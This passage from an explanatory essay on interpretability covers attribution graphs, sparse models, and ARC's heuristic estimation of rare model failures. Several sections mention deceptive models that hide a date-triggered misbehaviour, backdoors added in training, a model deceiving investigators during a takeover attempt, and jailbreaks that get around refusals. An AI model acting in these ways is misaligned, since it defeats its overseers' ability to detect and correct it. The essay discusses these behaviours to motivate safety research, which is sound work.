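- **Sparse sums.** Each artificial activation is exactly a sum of a few fixed directions. In real models, part of the SAE error barely shrinks as dictionaries grow, so their activations may contain something else.
- **Independence.** The artificial features occur independently of one another. In language, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", and this kind of dependence is what causes absorption.
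- **Known numbers.** The researchers knew how many features there were and how many were active on average. Nobody knows either number for a language model.

Even if a language model met these conditions, a recovery theorem would identify only the features that make up its activations. Those features may come from the text, as the equation $Wx=(WD)z$ shows, so researchers would still have to find out which of them the model uses.

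## Getting from features to the behaviour of the whole model

Even with a complete list of a model's features, all correctly labelled and all used by the model, researchers couldn't say what the model would do with a given prompt. That depends on how the features affect one another through dozens of layers and across all the tokens of the text, and a list of features doesn't describe those effects.

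### Behaviour that belongs to no single feature

In the prompt "The first letter of January is", the model makes its prediction at the token "is", but the information it needs is at "January". Until an attention head moves that information, nothing at "is" indicates that the answer is "J". Afterwards, an SAE might well find an active feature for "J" at "is", but the feature alone would not explain how the "J" got there.

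Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "starts with J" has strength 2 at "January" and the head copies it with a weight of 1. The score for "J" rises by 1.8 if the head gives "January" 90% of its attention, but by only 0.2 if it gives 10%. The feature at "January" is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the score by itself. The score also depends on the attention, which depends on how the features at "is" match those at "January".

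Answering "J" is a small example of emergent behaviour, which here means behaviour that results from many parts acting together across layers and tokens and cannot be attributed to any single feature. In machine learning, "emergent" more often describes abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger, but in the sense used here the model need not be large or the behaviour surprising. For example, no single part of the tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers can do the task alone. A false answer about a warranty would also be emergent if the model produced it by combining features with harmless-sounding labels.

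### How an attribution graph works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing these connections in large models, building on the transcoder work of Dunefsky and colleagues. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at one output for one prompt. Most nodes are features, and the number on each edge measures how much one node contributes to another.

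The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. With these outputs in place of the real ones, the result is a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement used 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

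The second step corrects the replacement model for the prompt being studied. At every layer and token, the researchers add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. Each difference becomes an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no label.

Next, they freeze the attention patterns. Every head attends exactly where it did when the original model processed the prompt, whatever happens to the features. They also freeze the scaling factors in layer normalisation. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum:

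$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier node $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on $t$. Each term is an edge in the graph. In the January example, the edge from "starts with J" to a later "say J" feature would be 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The graph includes the 0.9 but doesn't show why it has that value.

The last step is pruning. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and remove the least influential. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group features with similar roles by hand.

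### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest production model. For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features for saying "Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

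The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude represented Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt.

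Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers call their examples "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

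Error nodes are one reason for failure. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph they can account for. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 on completeness but only 0.61 on replacement, because a path with several steps has several chances to pass through an error node.

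Progress on these scores has been slow since then. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that its training method, which lets the number of active features vary between layers, raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer.

The errors can also concentrate on the prompts that matter most for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware using garbled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. A guarantee would have to cover unusual prompts like this one.

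The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude has "can't answer" features, which are switched off by features for familiar names. Explaining why Claude invents an answer may require knowing what kept a "can't answer" feature inactive, but tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and the graph doesn't show which ones matter.

A graph can match the output exactly and still describe the wrong mechanism. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the effects diverged further, and their sizes could become very different. The researchers suspect this is partly because the replacement model freezes layer normalisation, which rescales large changes in the original. These errors were measured,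 whereas those in the crosscoder proof grew with depth because the proof assumed the worst case.

### Explaining where the model attends

Graphs made with attention frozen don't show why the model attended to one token rather than another, so they are of little use when that is the interesting question. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

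Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added this missing step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as in the crosscoder work, and measured how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph. In this example, the heads attended to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested typical aunts' names instead.

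The same method partly explained how Claude answers multiple-choice questions. Certain attention heads attend to an option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. The researchers could not determine in detail how Claude decides which option is correct, because error nodes hid the inputs to that feature.

When Kamath and colleagues added attention, they used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders to keep the number of paths manageable, so the edges through MLPs are no longer exactly linear. The method also doesn't automatically explain competition between tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because the others have low scores, and researchers still have to check for this by hand.

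Other researchers are working on both parts of the problem. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both the attention and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer with sparse components, and recovers a circuit for repeating earlier text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) breaks attention scores into a few readable subspaces without starting from a dictionary of features.

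Graphs can now also explain outputs other than a single next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score that a linear probe gives for a concept. With a good probe for deception, researchers could use this method to trace which features raised its score. That would be more useful for safety than explaining why a model chose the word "yes", but each graph would still cover only one prompt.

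### Why one prompt gives no bound over all prompts

An attribution graph is a local explanation, meaning that it applies to one input. A global explanation would cover every input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected replacement model is identical to the original only on the prompt it was built for, because the error terms are specific to that prompt.

Changing a single word in the prompt may change the error nodes, the attention patterns and the set of active features. In the January example, the attention of 0.9 might fall to 0.1, and the edge would shrink from 1.8 to 0.2. A bound over all prompts would require proving how far each of these quantities can move, which the graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point and can be far off elsewhere.

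Making more graphs doesn't solve this. Even if researchers made graphs for a million random prompts and none contained a particular dangerous path, by the $3/n$ rule the path could still occur in up to about three prompts per million. That bound also holds only if the researchers could always recognise the path.

An attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that local explanations can mislead even in a simple case. Claude's tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that the head attends from the second part to the first. Their explanations of single examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They could find this cut-off because there were only 1,000 years to try.

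The same head also connects the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, and it helps the model track line width. Earlier researchers had found only its role in tracking line width because they were studying that task.

Luger and colleagues also studied a head that attends to places that don't belong with the others. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as in one country, when one was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, and they think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

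Global explanations are possible in principle, because some connections between features are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate such a connection by comparing what an earlier feature $s$ writes to the residual stream with what a later feature $t$ reads from it:

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

The connection between two features is a sum over the layers between them. Most of these connections are hard to interpret because of interference. Two features can have a large connection even if they are never active together in ordinary text, so the connection never affects what the model does on that text.

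To remove the interference, the researchers gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made the connections much easier to read, but relying on it for a guarantee is risky because an attacker might find a prompt that activates two features that never occur together in the sample. The method also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the connection looks unimportant even though the model may depend on it.

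Restricting the question to a narrow task helps more. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only the features involved in adding two numbers between 0 and 99, they could interpret most of the connections. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could also check what each feature did on all of them. Even on this task, they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They expect mislabelling to be a bigger problem for vaguer subjects such as refusal.

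### The complex-systems objection

Some critics think this approach is unlikely to work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to explain models through their neurons and circuits. They regard language models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and many weak, non-linear connections between them. People rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the effects of individual neurons.

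They also doubt that a large model could have a short explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, people could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A shorter explanation must leave things out, and it is likely to omit rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

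Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is the field's record. They describe a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in a 70-billion-parameter model. The components the researchers found explained the task less well when its format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh. They don't discuss attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier, and the Dallas experiment gave a real but narrow insight into a production model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to critics that the field's success stories are increasing quickly.

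The size argument is a stronger objection to human understanding than to proofs. For the models that pick the largest number, the tables in the cubic proof have more entries than the model has weights, yet checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model on every input. An explanation can be larger than the model and still support a useful bound, as long as a computer can check it quickly. This is why the Alignment Research Center looks for explanations that computers can use, whether or not people can.

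A partial explanation can also be sound, as in the hand-written proofs, where unexplained parts only loosen the bound. Higher-level explanations can work too, just as an engineer can calculate a safe pressure limit for a gas tank without tracking individual molecules.

This comparison is limited because the gas law relies on molecules moving more or less at random, whereas people choose some prompts deliberately to make a model fail. A high-level rule for a language model would have to hold for those prompts too, and a rule found by studying typical text might not.

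The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a proof of high accuracy may place no useful limit on harmful replies. All of them could come from inputs that the proof leaves unexplained.

Models may also have backup mechanisms. Kamath and colleagues had to change features in 3% to 10% of Claude's heads to stop it repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the right token. So showing that one circuit no longer produces a behaviour doesn't show that the model can't produce it.

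Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down method called representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. It may well be a better way to improve a model, but it provides no bound either, because someone would still have to prove what the model does when the pattern for honesty is strong.

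Nobody knows how large a faithful explanation of a language model would have to be. Some researchers have found that a circuit must include a large fraction of an ordinary model to recover 99% of the model's performance on a task. They disagree about whether this is because models are inherently messy or because the methods are still primitive.

Building the graph from the model's own neurons can avoid error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph with all the neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves nothing out of the MLPs but doesn't simplify them. When only 10 to 100 units could be active, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not.

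### Training models that are easier to explain

If ordinary models are too tangled to explain, developers could train different ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, so training was less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

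They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. At the same overall performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, whose weights are mostly non-zero. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

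The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, so the model correctly uses two closing brackets. In 100 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.02, so the model uses only one.

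Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake on long lists. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting extra opening brackets in a comment. An attribution graph for one short list would not have supported such predictions, because it would have treated the attention pattern as fixed. The circuit describes how the model calculates the average, so it applies to lists of any length.

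This is much closer to what a proof needs, but it is not yet a bound. Gao and colleagues set the rest of the model to average values, whereas a proof would have to allow for the most harmful ones. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. A proof would have to bound the effect of the other 32 and any effect the rest of the model has on the answer. That may be feasible for a model this sparse. The bracket circuit would be harder, because its components have 283 connections, and some parts the researchers left out have another 1,217.

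Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models with the same abilities. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

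Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

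Gao and colleagues propose using bridges to study a narrow but important subject such as deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything a model does. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so a guarantee about the dense model would again have to account for reconstruction errors. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

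Another option, which takes less compute, is to make only part of an already trained model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention. Accounting for 90% of the effects that features have on one another through attention then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in ordinary GPT-2. A proof about such a model would have to cover far fewer attention effects, but it would still have to cover the interactions in the MLPs.

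## Estimating instead of proving

Even after researchers find a clear circuit, a proof has to allow for the most harmful effect that the rest of the model could have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs will ever be feasible for a large network. It wants to estimate that effect instead of assuming the worst case.

### Why proof may be too strict

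According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the basic problem is that a proof must cover even interactions unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Tightening the bound would require proving that the resulting errors don't line up in a harmful way, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure.

About a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved that this share holds in the long run. Mathematicians still expect it to, because it would if the digits had no pattern. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It means assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and making the best estimate on that assumption. If someone finds more structure, the estimate changes.

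Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. Suppose a curve-detecting neuron in a vision model excites another curve detector in a later layer. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect, whereas a researcher giving a heuristic explanation assumes there is none until someone finds one.

An example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how many samples this could save. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

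In ARC's example, people know enough about the model to tell that the conditions are independent. A heuristic explanation could also assume independence by default, which is riskier. Someone who knows only the three probabilities can prove only that a catastrophe happens on at most one in a million inputs, because the conditions might always occur together. If they do, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

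ARC tried the approach on the transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. Its estimate roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimate came much closer to the transformer's true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

The remainders in that model's attention table suggest why. Random entries gave a figure much closer to the real error than the worst-case bounds that took less compute. But the figure was too low, so a safety argument that relied on it would have been too optimistic. A proved bound can't fail in this way. A heuristic estimate can, and it doesn't come with a stated probability of being wrong, as a certificate does.

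### Counting surprise

If explanations don't have to be proofs, people need another way to tell good ones from bad ones. ARC suggests surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a behaviour still looks like luck. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total for an explanation has two parts:

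$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the coincidences the explanation itself relies on. It corresponds to a proof's length, and the second part to the bound's tightness.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves both use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

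| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total | Estimated share of TRUE outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 75% |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 78% |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 100% |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

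An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Once someone notices that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415, bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND.

The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter, exactly one of each pair of corresponding positions has a NOT. In later layers, either both positions have one or neither does. This makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, so at least one of them is TRUE a little more often. The pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to describe, which almost cancels the gain.

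Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this pattern takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not (A and B)" means "(not A) or (not B)", so the two patterns together make the bottom half the opposite of the top half. One half is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

The last explanation happens to be a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general. The example also shows two difficulties. Noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, but someone who stopped there would still expect 64 inputs to give FALSE, when none do. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit, although the full explanation depends on it, so an automatic search that judged each step by its immediate gain would have little reason to take this step.

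ARC decides when an explanation is complete by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer built one half at random and the other as its opposite, so there is probably nothing more to find. In a neural network, the selection comes from training. ARC describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

### A possible role for features

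ARC suggests learning explanations of large models instead of writing them by hand. An explanation would start as a general form with adjustable numbers, and gradient descent would adjust those numbers to minimise the total surprise while the model itself is training. One such form is an activation model, a probability distribution over the model's internal activations. ARC mentions variational autoencoders, which can represent such a distribution, and compares their role to that of sparse autoencoders in current research.

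An ordinary SAE describes one activation at a time. To estimate average behaviour, we would also need to know how often each feature is active, how strongly, and together with which others. The SAE's training loss would also have to change, because good reconstruction with few features doesn't necessarily make the model's behaviour less surprising.

A heuristic estimate would handle the reconstruction error more easily than a proof, because it could assume that the error vector points in a random direction. In the example of the French question, that assumption would have been wrong, because the error vector, of length 0.8, pointed in the direction that affected the next neuron most.

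Readable labels would no longer matter. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm would need to use it.

### Estimating the chance of rare outputs

ARC mainly intends to use these estimates to find failures too rare to show up in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests before then would reveal the problem, but the mechanism that checks the date would already be in the weights.

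*Competing with sampling* describes how developers might use such estimates. They would build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophic output while searching for input distributions that increase it. Random sampling is far too slow to estimate that probability if catastrophes are rare. The scheme also needs a detector that a more capable model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

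In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling. According to ARC's summary, it did not do better than methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output, but there are theoretical cases where such a search fails.

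### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. For a network $M$ and a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimate $G$ should satisfy

$$\big(G-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

using about as much computation as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, for example, the estimate has to be about as accurate as an average over 10,000 random inputs.

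The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure and not from the assumption that a few examples represent the rest. ARC illustrates the difference with a network whose known structure suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on all 100 of the inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, while a mechanistic method would give $100/2^n$, because nothing known about the structure connects those 100 inputs to the others.

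This looks like a handicap, and in this example it probably gives a much worse answer. ARC reasons that if the network does output 1 everywhere, there must be a short explanation, and that a method that has to use such explanations should eventually do far better than sampling on highly structured networks. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always match sampling when given a suitable explanation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the practical version of the principle, finding the explanation would take about as much computation as training the model, roughly doubling the total computation.

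### Networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached this goal for wide MLPs with random weights, which is how networks start before training. The method estimates a particular network's average output on random inputs from its weights, without running the network.

If the input to a ReLU neuron follows the standard bell curve, the neuron's average output can be calculated without sampling and is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions, so it closely follows a bell curve. The method starts from this approximation and works through the network layer by layer, adding corrections based on cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order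 ones measure departures from the bell curve. Tracking them up to order $K$ gives a squared error that shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

The researchers proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling for the same average error. This holds if the network is wide enough and the error small enough. They then tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With equal computation, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight, it did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried.

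The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers made the last neuron output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. About 5,700 samples provide very little information about events rarer than one in 5,700. With equivalent computation, the new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000.

These savings are in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related work that roughly matches or beats sampling on some random geometric and logical problems but is further behind on a problem about random matrices.

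A random network hasn't been trained, so it has no hidden trigger to find. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

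Depth makes estimation difficult even in untrained networks. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd started a contest with a $100,000 prize pool to estimate the outputs of deeper random networks. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling.

Contestants' own reports are mixed. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that switched from a mechanistic method to an improved form of sampling and scored 23 times better. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines the two approaches, weighting the mechanistic estimate 75% and sampling 25%. Neither report shows which approach is best, because most contestants didn't publish their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had beaten theirs, and nearly all of those 864 had no public description.

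### Tiny trained networks that nobody can explain

Trained networks are difficult even when tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on models that read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest.

The simplest of these that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The difference between its two answer scores has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in each of six regions. In four regions, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ would have to be equal, but they match only to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore fails only when the numbers are almost tied, on a share of inputs equal to about

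$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply that much selection, so it considers the model fully understood.

For a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model.

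The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found a neuron that tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others that track the largest number with a different one excluded. Using this idea, ARC built a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it could describe only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons this way. Most of the others have denser connections, and the errors in the descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex.

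ARC had readable features and a working algorithm based on them, but no estimate of the trained model's accuracy that could compete with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still described this goal as "surprisingly difficult to achieve" for models of this size.

The number of parameters isn't the main obstacle, since the models that pick the largest of four numbers have 8,320 weights. The 432-parameter model reuses its weights for each number it reads, which makes it behave like a much deeper network.

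### Christiano's plan

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on random networks, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better training loss. He sees this as a backup in case current alignment methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely.

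The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they found. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. If that is true, gradient descent could find explanations for the behaviours it creates.

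### Objections and replies

A heuristic estimate is least reliable when the dangerous structure is the part nobody has noticed. In the example with three conditions, a deceptive model might cause them to occur together. To address this, ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it includes whatever training adds to the weights, even backdoors.

This answer requires access to the whole training process, which may be unavailable for a model built on an older one. ARC also aims for accuracy on average over the random choices made in training, so the estimate for a particular model could still be inaccurate. ARC does not require the estimation method to check that an explanation is true, so a mistaken explanation could make a dangerous model look safe, whereas in a compact proof it would only loosen the bound.

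Some critics doubt that everything has a short explanation, even in mathematics. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Most mathematicians believe it, but the critics know of no simple reason why it should be true. ARC accepts that real counterexamples could obstruct its approach.

Language models raise a further problem, because much of what they learn has no explanation inside the network. A model completes "Marie" with "Curie" because people wrote about Marie Curie. An explanation has to take such facts as given, but it mustn't do the same with "the model behaves well when tested", since deception could be the reason. Critics see no clear way to tell the two kinds of fact apart. ARC lists the problem as unsolved, and Christiano says one of ARC's most ambitious goals is to separate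 what a model has learned about the world from how it computes. ARC's work on small models with exactly defined tasks largely avoids the question.

Another objection, from a reader of Christiano's post, is that even a complete explanation of a model's computation wouldn't show which parts matter for alignment, because that depends on what people want and on the situation. Christiano agrees that the system would never report that a model is "trying" to do something. He would instead use it to estimate the probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model tries to take over, unless the model can also deceive the investigators, a case he acknowledges needs more work. Replacing a definition of deception with the result of an investigation makes the specification problem easier but doesn't remove it.

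The most common doubt is whether these methods can work for large models. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, and at least one critic who knows the agenda well puts the chance near zero. Christiano replies that success would reduce the risk of an AI takeover enough to justify the attempt. He says ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He also says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

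## Using features as evidence without a proof

Nobody can yet prove or reliably estimate how often a large model will misbehave, but developers still have to decide whether to release one. They can treat features as ordinary evidence in that decision, alongside test results. How much weight this evidence deserves depends largely on whether features reveal problems that simpler methods would miss.

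### Detecting harmful requests

The simplest alternative to an SAE feature is a linear probe, which Chanin and colleagues used to find the direction for "starts with S". A probe learns one concept from labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, compared how well the two detect, from a model's activations, that a user wants help with something harmful. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model would refuse it.

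The experiment used 4,046 training prompts and the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with a dangerous text, such as count its words. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

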